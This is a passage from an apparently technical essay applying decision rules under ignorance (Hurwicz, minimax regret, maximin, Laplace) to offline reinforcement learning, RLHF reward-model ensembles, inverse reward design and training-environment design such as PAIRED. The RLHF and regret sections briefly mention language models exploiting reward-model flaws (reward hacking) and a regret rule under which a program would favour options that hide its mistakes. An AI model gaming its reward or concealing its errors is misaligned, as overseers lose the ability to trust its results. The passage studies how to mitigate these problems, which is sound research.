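BCQ gives the worst-case value a weight of 0.75, three times the weight of the best-case value. With these weights, Hurwicz's rule selects arm 1, which scores 0.579 against 0.528.

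This exchange rate has no upper limit, so a large enough best case can outweigh almost any pessimism. In an example from *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), an option worth between 4.8 and 6.0 loses to a rival whenever the weight on the worst case is below 944/944.1, or about 0.9999, because the rival's advantage in the best case is 9,440 times its disadvantage in the worst. In a learning system, an implausibly high best case is often an error. If the higher of BCQ's two estimates for an action is too high by 100, the action's score is too high by 25, while the plain minimum is unaffected.

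The weight also depends on what the designers apply it to. D'Adamo (2023), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, names Hurwicz and uses his rule to decide who should get a treatment when the data give only bounds on its effect. The weight can apply to the outcomes with and without treatment, or to the difference between them. Moving from arm 1 to arm 2 changes the mean by between −0.272 and 0.443. A Hurwicz score of this change turns negative at a weight of 0.62, whereas scoring the arms separately puts the switch to arm 1 at 0.66. A designer with a weight of 0.64 would therefore choose arm 2 when scoring the arms separately and arm 1 when scoring the change.

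D'Adamo shows that with a weight of one half on the difference, the rule makes the same choice as minimax regret if the designers have not ruled out the policy it recommends. Both give the treatment if the midpoint of the bounds is positive. In D'Adamo's application to a job-training programme, two versions of maximin enrolled nobody.

### Two rules that look like Hurwicz's

In 1952, the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise for people who have a prior but don't fully trust it. In its simplest form, the rule scores an option by a weighted average of its expected payoff under the prior and its worst payoff. Another common formula takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, such as a multiple of the standard deviation.

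With two networks and equal prior weights, both formulas can give the same score as Hurwicz's rule. BCQ's mixture equals the average of the two values minus a quarter of the gap between them, which is both the average minus half a standard deviation and the midpoint between the average and the minimum. With BEAR's four networks, the three rules can lead to three different choices.

| Action | Values from four networks | Hurwicz, weight 0.75 | Half average, half worst | Average minus half a standard deviation |
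|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0, 0, 0, 12 | **3** | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| K | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.25 | **2.25** | 2.25 |
| L | 0, 5, 5, 5 | 1.25 | 1.88 | **2.67** |

Hurwicz's rule selects J because of one high estimate that the other three networks contradict. *Approximating multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems with the OWA criterion* (2018) describes the rule as a weighted sum of sorted outcomes that gives weight only to the first and last. Hodges and Lehmann's rule also counts the outcomes in between, so with equal prior weights it satisfies strong dominance. It also satisfies preference for mixing, but its average makes it sensitive to split states and its minimum makes it sensitive to state bonuses.

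### Optimism and exploration

A pessimism weight of 0 means choosing the action with the highest upper bound, which many online algorithms do to explore. Suppose the true means are 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. An optimistic program starts with arm 2 and switches after about 120 more trials, when arm 2's upper bound falls below arm 1's. Each of those trials yields 0.1 less reward on average than arm 1 would. If arm 2's true mean is instead 0.8, the optimistic program keeps using it, while a maximin program that never tries arm 2 gets 0.2 less reward per trial on average, forever.

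Fujimoto and colleagues point out that even accidental overestimates may help an online agent explore. Optimism makes sense when the agent can test its guesses and survive the bad ones, as in a simulator.

Designers can also be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. For example, a program might consider only drug doses whose highest plausible rate of side effects is below a limit, and choose the one with the highest plausible benefit. This uses a pessimism weight of 0 for benefit and 1 for side effects. The method does not combine the two into a single Hurwicz score, because no benefit can make up for exceeding the limit. As data narrow the range of plausible side-effect rates, more doses may qualify.

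*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) divides optimism and pessimism differently. One of its examples is a car merging into traffic, where other drivers react to what the car does. The algorithm assumes the most favourable plausible model of how the world responds, for both reward and safety, but the least favourable behaviour by the other drivers. The average loss of reward and the average safety violation per episode both provably tend to zero. However, the guarantee allows violations early on. The algorithm also chooses the other drivers' behaviour during training, which is possible in a simulator but not on a public road.

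### Uncertain rewards in learning from human feedback

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Some of these responses may score well without being good. To limit this, developers subtract from the score β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point.

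Another defence is to train several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines their scores by taking the average (Laplace's rule over the reward models), the lowest score (maximin), or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also takes the lowest score, but derives the scores from language models trained directly on the comparisons.

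Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They begin with a probability distribution p over the reward r of a response and give two ways to choose a single number to replace it.

- Optimistic branch: β × ln( E[ e^(r/β) ] )
- Pessimistic branch: −β × ln( E[ e^(−r/β) ] )

The optimistic branch comes from shifting rewards so that none is above zero, treating e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal, and averaging over p. The resulting value is never below the average reward, so uncertainty makes a response look better. The pessimistic branch is the entropic formula that Bäuerle and Rieder apply to returns, with θ equal to 1/β. In this formula, an imaginary adversary can change p but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each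 reward by e^(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight toward low rewards.

A very large β gives the average, and a very small one gives the lowest score. If p is a normal distribution, the score is exactly the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

The pessimistic branch is a soft minimum, not a Hurwicz score, so it depends on how many reward models give each score. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 5 and the other two give it 0. With β at 1, the pessimistic score is 1.58. If only two models gave it 5 and eight gave it 0, the pessimistic score would be 0.22. Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.75 on the worst case gives 1.25 in both cases, because the highest and lowest scores are the same.

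The two rules also respond differently to very high scores. If the eight models' score rises from 5 to 100, the Hurwicz score rises from 1.25 to 25, while the pessimistic score rises only from 1.58 to 1.61. The low scores from the other two models are enough to cap the pessimistic score, which usefully protects against a language model that exploits a flaw shared by most of the reward models.

The formula needs probabilities, so it is not strictly a rule for decisions under ignorance. With an ensemble, each reward model normally gets equal probability, so splitting one state into several can change the score. Multiplying all rewards by ten without changing β also moves the score closer to the minimum, which violates Milnor's linearity axiom.

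For ensembles of three to ten models, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from so few scores. But they show that the formula's result can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble. In the example with eight scores of 5 and two of 0, lowering β to 0.25 gives an exact score of 0.4, while the variance formula gives −4.9. Even if the two low scores were 0.1 instead of 0, the formula would rank the response below one that all ten models score at 0, which breaks weak dominance.

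### Preference for mixing in a learner

BCQ and BEAR score each action separately, so the Hurwicz rule's violation of preference for mixing does not appear in their training targets. If two actions each score 5, a coin toss between them has an average score of 5.

Under Hurwicz's rule, it matters whether designers score whole policies or individual actions. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes and there are three possible maps. The first route yields a reward of 10 under map 1, the second yields 12 under map 2, and each yields nothing otherwise. With a weight of 0.75 on the worst case, the routes score 2.5 and 3. A policy of taking the second route 30 per cent of the time and the first route otherwise has a best case of 7 and a worst case of 0, so it scores 1.75, which is lower than either route alone.

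A training method that changes the policy gradually can therefore get stuck on the first route, because every small move toward the better route lowers the score. This doesn't happen under maximin when the learner can mix whole policies, because shifting some probability toward a policy with a better worst case always improves the worst case.

One way to avoid the trap is to assume that each map in turn supplies the best case, find the policy with the highest score under that assumption, and keep the best of the resulting policies. The paper on the OWA criterion uses this approach to reduce a Hurwicz problem with K states to K worst-case problems. This is practical for three maps but not for a continuous range of models.

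### Who sets the weight

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) calls the weight a pessimism index and treats it as a description of the decision maker's attitude toward ambiguity. D'Adamo likewise lets the user choose it. In BCQ, the weight is 0.75 for every task, so anyone who uses the standard settings adopts the attitude of the researchers who chose that value.

The same weight can also produce different amounts of caution. If the networks' errors are independent and normally distributed, a weight of 0.75 lowers the average estimate by 0.28 standard deviations with two networks and by 0.51 with four. At the same weight, BEAR's four networks therefore make it nearly twice as cautious as BCQ, which has two. Caution also depends on the confidence level. In the two-arm example, the choice changes at a weight of 0.71 with 90 per cent intervals and 0.57 with 99 per cent intervals.

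A percentage of pessimism may also refer to which models an agent considers, rather than how much weight it gives the worst case. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a "95% pessimistic" agent takes the most probable models that together cover 95 per cent of its beliefs and plans for the worst of them, so its pessimism weight in Hurwicz's rule is 1.

Tuning the weight by experiment is difficult in offline learning. Wu and colleagues did their tuning by running the trained policies in the simulated environments, which designers with only a dataset cannot do. They also checked whether the values an algorithm learns could replace these runs, but found them a poor guide to actual performance. Data quality offers some guidance, since Ni and colleagues had most success without pessimism when the data were poor.

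Even with perfect tests, the weight on the worst case that gives the highest average return may not be the one that people exposed to that case would choose. A hospital could ask its doctors and patients how many units of best-case gain would make up for one unit of worst-case loss. An answer of three corresponds to a weight of 0.75, and an answer of nine to 0.9.

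## Minimax regret when the reward function is uncertain

It is much harder for a hospital to get a whole reward function from its doctors than a single exchange rate between gains and losses. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons. People can usually say which outcomes they prefer, but they struggle to say by how much in numbers. An MDP needs such a number for every action in every state, and one small test problem required 900. People also confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. For example, a student may rate an exam highly because of the career it leads to, and a program that treats this rating as an immediate reward would count the career twice.

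A program can learn transition probabilities by watching what happens, but it usually can't observe what a particular user wants. Regan and Boutilier therefore accept a rough description of the reward function and look for a policy that never falls far short of the best possible policy under any reward function that fits the description. They call this rule minimax regret and credit it to Savage, noting that he suggested it without endorsing it.

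### Regret over a set of reward functions

In this method, the designers know the transition probabilities, and the unknown reward function r belongs to a feasible set. The calculations describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The policy's return is then

r · f = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a).

With g standing for the frequencies of a rival policy, the definition has three stages:

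- regret(f, r) = max over g of (r · g − r · f)
- maximum regret(f) = max over feasible r of regret(f, r)
- minimax regret = min over f of maximum regret(f)

Minimax regret under reward uncertainty is Savage's rule, with policies as rows and reward functions as columns. If the minimax regret is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ on average, whichever feasible reward function is the true one.

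Memory does not help an agent reduce its maximum regret if the agent gets no evidence about the true reward during a run. Grand-Clément proves the corresponding result for maximin over rewards, using the fact that any policy with memory has the same visitation frequencies as some policy without it. The argument also applies to regret, because regret depends on a policy only through these frequencies.

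Suppose a robot can go or stay, and two reward functions are feasible.

| Option | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 10 | 0 | **1** |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | **1** | 9 |

Under maximin the robot stays, and it would still stay if going were worth 1,000 under reward 2. Under minimax regret it goes, accepting a possible regret of 1 to avoid a possible regret of 9. If it may randomize, going with probability x gives an expected regret of x under reward 1 and 9(1 − x) under reward 2. These are equal at x = 0.9, so the robot goes 90 per cent of the time and its largest expected regret is 0.9. Randomizing doesn't change the maximin choice, because any chance of going lowers the expected return under reward 1.

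As with any comparison between reward functions, the choice to go depends on both using the same unit.

### Finding the policy

As in a robust MDP, one can picture an adversary, but this one picks a rival policy as well as a reward function. Regan and Boutilier avoid listing every such pair by adding them only as needed:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of pairs. This is a linear program.
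2. Find the pair, out of all feasible ones, that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the pair to the list and repeat.

In the example, suppose the list starts with reward 2 and the rival "go". Step 1 then selects always going, which has no regret against that pair. Step 2 finds reward 1 and the rival "stay", which give a regret of 1. With both pairs on the list, step 1 selects going with probability 0.9. Step 2 finds no regret above 0.9, so the search ends.

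Step 2 is the slow part because the reward function and the rival policy vary together. Regan and Boutilier's exact method uses a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, which is practical only for small MDPs. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the method much faster, and the resulting minimax regret figures were off by well under 10 per cent on average. However, this shortcut can miss the worst pair of reward function and rival policy and so understate the regret, so the figure is no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

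*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimizing the maximum regret over a finite list of MDPs is NP-hard when the policy may use neither memory nor randomness. The MDPs can differ in transitions as well as rewards. The paper also studies the case where designers will learn which MDP is the true one shortly before deployment, but can prepare only a few policies. A rescue team, for example, has to practise its plans before it knows which roads are blocked. In every benchmark, the largest drop in regret came from preparing two policies instead of one, and the second policy often brought regret close to zero.

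### Why regret does not split into time steps

If the user gives separate lower and upper limits for each reward, every policy has the same worst case, in which each reward is at its lower limit. Designers can therefore find the maximin policy by solving one ordinary Bellman equation. The worst case for regret differs between policies. Regret equals r · (g − f), where g and f measure how often the rival and the policy collect each reward. It is therefore largest when the rewards that the rival collects more often than the policy are high and those it collects less often are low. Which rewards fall into each group depends on both policies as a whole.

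Regan and Boutilier point out that calculating maximum regret step by step would give the adversary too much power, because the adversary could choose a different reward at each step. Suppose a robot works or rests at each of two steps. Resting earns 0.4, and working earns an unknown amount between 0 and 1 that is the same both times. Working once and resting once has a maximum regret of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for working twice and 1.2 for resting twice. Adding up the maximum regret at each step gives 1 for the mixed plan, as if work earned 0 when the robot worked and 1 when it rested. That is more than the 0.8 for working twice, so the robot would wrongly choose to work twice.

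Splitting can fail even when no reward occurs twice. Suppose a robot can take Z now, or enter a room and choose between X and Y. X is worth between 0 and 10, Y is worth 4, and Z is worth between 0 and 7.

| Plan | Largest regret at the start | Largest regret in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Take Z | 10 | – |
| Enter and take X | 7 | **4** |
| Enter and take Y | **6** | 6 |

At the start, the best plan by minimax regret is to enter the room and take Y. Once the agent is in the room, Z is no longer available, so X's largest regret falls from 7 to 4 and X looks better than Y. An algorithm that works backward from the last step would choose X before considering Z and miss the best plan. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a modified minimax regret that avoids such reversals. A later section covers how these reversals harm an agent that keeps recalculating.

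### Questions that reduce regret

Regan and Boutilier use the regret calculation to decide what to ask the user. Each question has the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is halfway between the current limits on that reward, so either answer halves the interval. Users can answer without thinking in numbers, by saying whether they prefer an outcome for certain or a lottery between a better and a worse one. If every lottery uses the same best and worst outcomes, the answers also put all of one user's rewards on a common scale.

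One way to pick the next question is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. The other is to multiply each interval's width by how often the current policy or its strongest rival takes the corresponding action, and ask about the reward with the largest product. Under the second method, an interval of width 2 with a visitation frequency of 3 comes before one of width 10 with a frequency of 0.1.

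The experiments combined each way of choosing questions with maximin and with minimax regret. On 20 random MDPs, each with 50 unknown rewards, minimax regret with frequency-weighted questions brought the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50. At the end, the reward intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval reduced this to 15.6 per cent but lowered regret more slowly, because many answers did not affect the choice of policy.

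A second test involved sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 per cent of the combinations. With the corresponding maximin procedure, the questions covered 68 per cent of the combinations and the final policies were worse.

Minimax regret even gave higher worst-case returns than maximin on the random MDPs, except in the early stages, because it led to better questions for the simulated users. With the same information, it could not have done better than maximin, which by definition selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. The simulated users answered every question correctly, which real users would not.

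Once the chosen policy's maximum regret is zero, it is optimal under every remaining reward function, and all four classic rules permit choosing it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for using regret to decide what to ask and when to stop asking than for using it to choose a policy when nobody can answer more questions.

### When the agent gains new options

Suppose the robot in the first example learns to leap, which is worth 12 under reward 1 and −20 under reward 2.

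| Option | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 10 | **1** | 12 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 9 | **11** |
| Leap | 12 | −20 | – | 30 |

Without randomizing, minimax regret now selects staying instead of going, even though leaping comes last. Maximin selects staying both before and after.

If the robot may randomize, minimax regret makes it go with probability 5/7, leap with probability 2/7 and never stay. Maximin also makes it leap, about 24 per cent of the time, because this mixture has a worst-case expected return of 2.86, compared with 1 for staying. Each leap returns −20 under reward 2, so designers can't assume that either rule will avoid a dangerous option.

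A new option can change how minimax regret ranks the old ones only if it beats all of them in some state, as leaping does under reward 1. If the user's answers had ruled out reward 1, learning to leap would have changed nothing. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this requirement makes minimax regret immune to the decoy effect, in which people switch to an option after seeing a clearly worse version of it.

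In a learning system, the menu also depends on which policies are included in the comparison. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) measures regret against the best policy in a chosen class, the same one the designers search. A larger neural network or a new tool enlarges that class. This may raise the best achievable return much more under some reward functions than under others, which could reverse the ranking of two old policies. An agent might then behave differently after an update even in tasks where it never uses the new tool, and safety tests of the old version would not cover the change.

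Designers could keep the list of rival policies fixed across updates. The ranking of the old policies would then stay the same, but δ would no longer limit how far the agent falls short of what it can now achieve. Designers should also remove forbidden actions from the rival policies. Otherwise a forbidden action can still determine what the agent does.

### Planning for the worst reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer has already written, called the proxy reward, as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training environment has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize it. A robot that takes her reward function literally drives through lava when it encounters some.

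The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the proxy's behaviour in training),

where a higher β means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over true rewards. Since the training environment had no lava, the proxy is no evidence about lava's value, and the distribution remains wide there.

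The robot then plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains that one way is to sample reward functions from the distribution and maximize the worst-case reward, which is maximin over the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot goes around the lava. In another test, two sensors always agreed in training but now disagree about some squares, and the robot heads for a target on which they agree.

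A robot that used minimax regret might cross the lava. Suppose crossing saves time worth 2, and the lava is worth anything from −10 to 10. Crossing could be 8 worse than going around, so maximin avoids it. But going around could be 12 worse than crossing, so minimax regret selects crossing. If the designers rule out positive values for lava, going around can be at most 2 worse, and both rules avoid the lava. Maximin therefore only requires designers to limit how bad an unfamiliar thing might be, while minimax regret also requires a limit on how good it might be.

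Maximin has a different weakness here, its sensitivity to state bonuses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the training features by a constant leaves the inferred distribution unchanged, so the proxy doesn't determine the absolute level of a reward function, but maximin's choice depends on that level. Using regret avoids this problem. So does comparing rewards with those of some baseline behaviour, which the 2023 paper lists as another option.

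*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a maximin method that includes both a baseline and a common unit. Its uncertainty set contains reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy in the situations a trusted reference policy visits. These functions all have the same mean and standard deviation in those situations, so maximizing the worst-case return also maximizes the guaranteed gain over the reference policy. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that relies on a single proxy but penalizes departures from the reference policy.

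The set of possible reward functions places no limit on rewards in states the reference policy never visits. Maximin therefore keeps the agent away from those states. Minimax regret over the same set could not rank policies if rival policies could visit those states, because the rewards there might be arbitrarily high and every policy would have unlimited regret.

### Regret in language-model training

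Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to the reward models used to train language models. For each prompt, they assume that the reward model's errors, ignoring their signs, add up to at most δ across all possible responses. If π(i) is the probability of response i and r(i) is its score, the two rules use these formulas:

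- Worst-case reward: average score − δ × (largest π(i))
- Largest regret: δ + max over i of [r(i) − δπ(i)] − average score

Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. Maximin gives the top two responses a probability of 50 per cent each, while minimax regret gives them 75 and 25 per cent. Maximin spreads probability to limit the damage from any single error, whereas minimax regret gives the second response only as much probability as its chance of being the better one warrants. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, the minimax-regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the maximin policy. Their proof does not cover reward models that rank bad responses above good ones, which is the more worrying kind of error.

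Although regret can't be split into time steps, it can be split into prompts if the model can choose its response to each prompt separately and an error on one prompt doesn't restrict errors on others. Unlike a step into a room, an answer to one prompt doesn't change the options for the next. In practice, the same network answers every prompt, so the split is only approximate.

Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on one reward model and scored its responses with a larger one. At its peak, the minimax-regret method raised the score by 1.43, compared with 0.79 for maximin, and 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard methods that treat the reward model as correct. A simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17, so the full version's lead over the standard methods comes from its two refinements. It spreads its correction over several sampled responses, and it raises δ as the language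 model moves away from its starting point. The scores come from a reward model rather than human raters, and the researchers used that same model to tune their settings.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the rule to the choice of training environments, which the next section covers.

### Manski's defence and the axiomatic reply

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, prefers minimax regret to maximin partly because it makes better use of data. Suppose a planner must choose between two treatments after a randomized trial. Under maximin, the planner can ignore the trial, because both treatments do as badly as possible in the worst state, whatever the planner does with the data. If equal numbers of patients received each treatment, minimax regret is nearly the same as picking the treatment with the better average outcome. The pessimistic offline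 methods make use of data only because they remove the worst states with a confidence interval before applying maximin.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a planner who knows the average welfare under the current policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of people who prefer a new one. Under maximin the planner always keeps the current policy, but under minimax regret the planner adopts the new one if the share in favour exceeds the current average. If that average is 0.6, the new policy needs more than 60 per cent support.

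Manski also argues that regret measures how much worse a decision is because the chooser doesn't know the true state. In the 2026 paper, Manski shows that, for two treatments, the regret of a decision procedure in a given state is the probability of choosing the worse treatment times the resulting loss of welfare. A 5 per cent chance of losing 10 therefore counts the same as a 50 per cent chance of losing 1. Conventional hypothesis tests fix the error probabilities in advance, regardless of how much welfare would be lost through each error.

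On Manski's reading, nobody has to feel regret or even find out what the best choice was. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, develops the psychological alternative, in which a loss counts only if the chooser will later know that another option would have been better. In one example, the first option yields 10, 10 or 2 in three states, and the second yields 1, 30 or 1. Minimax regret normally selects the second. If the chooser will see only the payoff, the psychological version selects the first, because a payoff of 10 does not reveal that the second would have yielded 30. A program that followed this version would favour options that hide its mistakes, so designers have good reason to use Manski's reading.

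The main objection to minimax regret, which the leaping robot illustrates, is that an undesirable option can change the choice among the others. Herman Chernoff argued in 1954 that it should not, and Binmore agrees. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* uses axioms from Arrow and Hurwicz to reject both minimax regret and Laplace's rule, and presents the result as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule.

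Manski replies that Chernoff relied on intuition alone, and that the axiom matters only if breaking it reduces welfare. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it. An option that did at least as well in every state would have no more regret in any state, so its maximum regret would be no higher and the first option would not be the only one selected. This answers the charge that the rule leads to plainly bad choices, but it doesn't favor the rule over maximin, which has the same property. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, find maximum regret an appealing measure but do not call any of the main criteria more intelligent than the others.

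Manski's reply is less convincing for designers of a learning system, who change the menu with every update and so must consider whether choices from different menus are consistent. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that violations of independence are very common under minimax regret. It also notes that pairwise comparisons can produce a cycle, a problem discussed in the section on agents that act over time.

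## Three rules compared on one problem: choosing training environments

Developers often train robots and game-playing agents in simulators, where failures do no real damage. A simulator has free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze or the friction of a floor, and developers must choose which settings to train the agent on. Researchers call each complete setting a level. If developers knew how often each level would come up after deployment, they could train on that mix and maximize the average return. Usually they know only which levels are possible, so they face a decision under ignorance, with policies as the options and levels as the states of nature.

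*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this task unsupervised environment design. The paper also refers to the decision rules by name, citing Milnor and Savage, and matches one rule to each of three training methods.

| Training method | Levels it trains on | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Levels drawn uniformly at random | Laplace |
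| Worst-case adversary | The level where the current policy earns least | Maximin |
| PAIRED | The level where the current policy falls furthest short of the best one | Minimax regret |

The three methods differ only in how they choose levels. Under all of them, the agent can learn to maximize its return on the levels it gets. This works even for minimax regret, because maximizing return on any single level also minimizes regret on that level.

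The match extends beyond these three cases. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in a finite problem, almost any sensible ranking of deterministic policies is a ranking by average return, provided that the mix of levels can depend on the policy being judged. The main condition is that a policy must rank above another if its worst return beats the other's best. For maximin, the mix puts all its weight on the policy's worst level. *COvolve* (2026), a paper on levels and policies written by language models, defines a minimax adversary the same way. Hurwicz's rule also fits the theorem, with weight w on the policy's worst level and 1 − w on its best.

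### How PAIRED works

Regret is hard to compute because it requires the best policy for each level. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, uses a second agent as a stand-in. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A program called the adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent the developers want to train, attempts the level several times. So does the second agent, the antagonist.
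3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to widen this gap, and the protagonist to narrow it.

The adversary gains nothing from impossible levels, because if it walls off the goal, both agents fail and the gap is zero. It gains most from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal at step M out of T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With 250 steps allowed, an antagonist earns 0.91 in a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.46 in one it solves in 150. If the protagonist fails both, the shorter maze produces the larger gap. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to build a harder one, so difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

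Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy if the three programs reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist could not do better even by changing together. This last condition is necessary because the programs can be in equilibrium even when the protagonist has learned nothing. This happens if the adversary builds only walled-off mazes and both agents would fail in every other maze too, since no program can then gain by changing alone. Without the condition, the proof guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Training also does not always reach an equilibrium.

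### A guarantee of success

The main argument for minimax regret here is a theorem about tasks with a clear line between success and failure. It has three conditions:

- Every return counts as either a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either class.
- Some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

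Under these conditions, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Let C be the gap between the classes. The policy in the third condition has a regret below C on every level, because the best possible result is at most a slightly better success or, on an impossible level, a slightly better failure. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so its maximum regret is higher and minimax regret does not select it.

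Dennis and colleagues use two tables to show that the other rules lack this property. In the first table, one policy returns 0 on both levels, and another returns 100 on one level and −1 on the other. If a return of 75 or more counts as success, only the second policy ever succeeds, but maximin selects the first because its worst return is 0 rather than −1.

The second table has five levels. A reliable policy returns 75 on every level. Five other policies each return 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Each of the five averages 80, so Laplace's rule ranks them all above the reliable policy. Unequal probabilities would not put the reliable policy first either, because the five policies' expected returns average 80 under any probabilities, so at least one is always above 75. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy because its largest regret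 is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

The second condition matters for safety because some failures are much worse than others. Suppose a bold policy returns 100 on a solvable level but crashes on an unsolvable one and returns −1,000, while a timid policy returns 0 on both. The theorem doesn't apply here because the returns for failure differ by 1,000. Minimax regret selects the timid policy, whose largest regret is 100 rather than 1,000. That may well be the right choice, but it shows that the guarantee of success wherever possible covers only tasks in which all failures are about equally bad.

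### Mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared the three methods on mazes with 13 × 13 usable tiles. The adversary placed the start, the goal and up to 50 walls, and the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch of its surroundings. They measured progress by the length of the shortest route through each maze the agent solved. Under PAIRED this length kept growing, to about 15 steps. It stayed much lower under domain randomization and under the worst-case adversary, including a version with populations of agents and adversaries.

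They then tested the trained agents on mazes that a person had designed, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | **40%** | **18%** |

The differences were small on simpler layouts, such as four connected rooms. PAIRED did better than the other methods when the agent needed a long route of a kind that random walls hardly ever produce. But it still failed most of the time on both of the hardest tests, so in practice it fell far short of the theorem's guarantee.

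A second experiment used a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward while the adversary twists its joints. The researchers limited the adversary's strength at first and raised the limit over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the worst-case adversary made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and the policy trained against it performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground.

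### Why the worst case is an unsolvable maze

A maze with a walled-off goal gives every policy a return of 0, the lowest possible in these tasks. If the training set may contain such a maze, every policy has the same worst case, so maximin ranks them all equally, regardless of skill.

| Policy | Open maze | Walled-off maze | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
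| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

This is another example of maximin's sensitivity to state bonuses, since adding a bonus of 1 for both policies in the walled-off maze would make maximin select the skilled one. The walled-off maze doesn't affect the choice under minimax regret, because every policy has zero regret there.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured the size of this effect in training. Its worst-case adversary could choose only from randomly generated mazes and edited copies of them. In most runs, about 80 per cent of the mazes the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of the random mazes that made up most of its supply. The agents almost never received a reward, so they failed to learn to solve even ordinary mazes.

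Removing the unsolvable mazes would only partly solve the problem. If the hardest remaining maze allows a return of at most 0.2, a policy that earns 0.2 in every maze is still a maximin policy, even if other mazes allow 0.9.

### What "uniform" means

Domain randomization avoids concentrating training on levels the agent cannot solve, but it needs a probability for every level. Jiang objects that randomizing over a large space of simulated environments requires arbitrary assumptions about their distribution. Even sampling uniformly at random makes such an assumption, because the resulting distribution depends on how the designers describe the simulator.

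Suppose a delivery robot will work on floors whose friction coefficient lies anywhere between 0.1 and 1, and the robot can't tell the floors apart in advance. Driving fast returns 10, except on floors with friction below 0.2, where it returns −5. Driving slowly always returns 6. One programmer samples the friction coefficient uniformly, while another samples the stopping distance, which is inversely proportional to friction, uniformly over the corresponding range.

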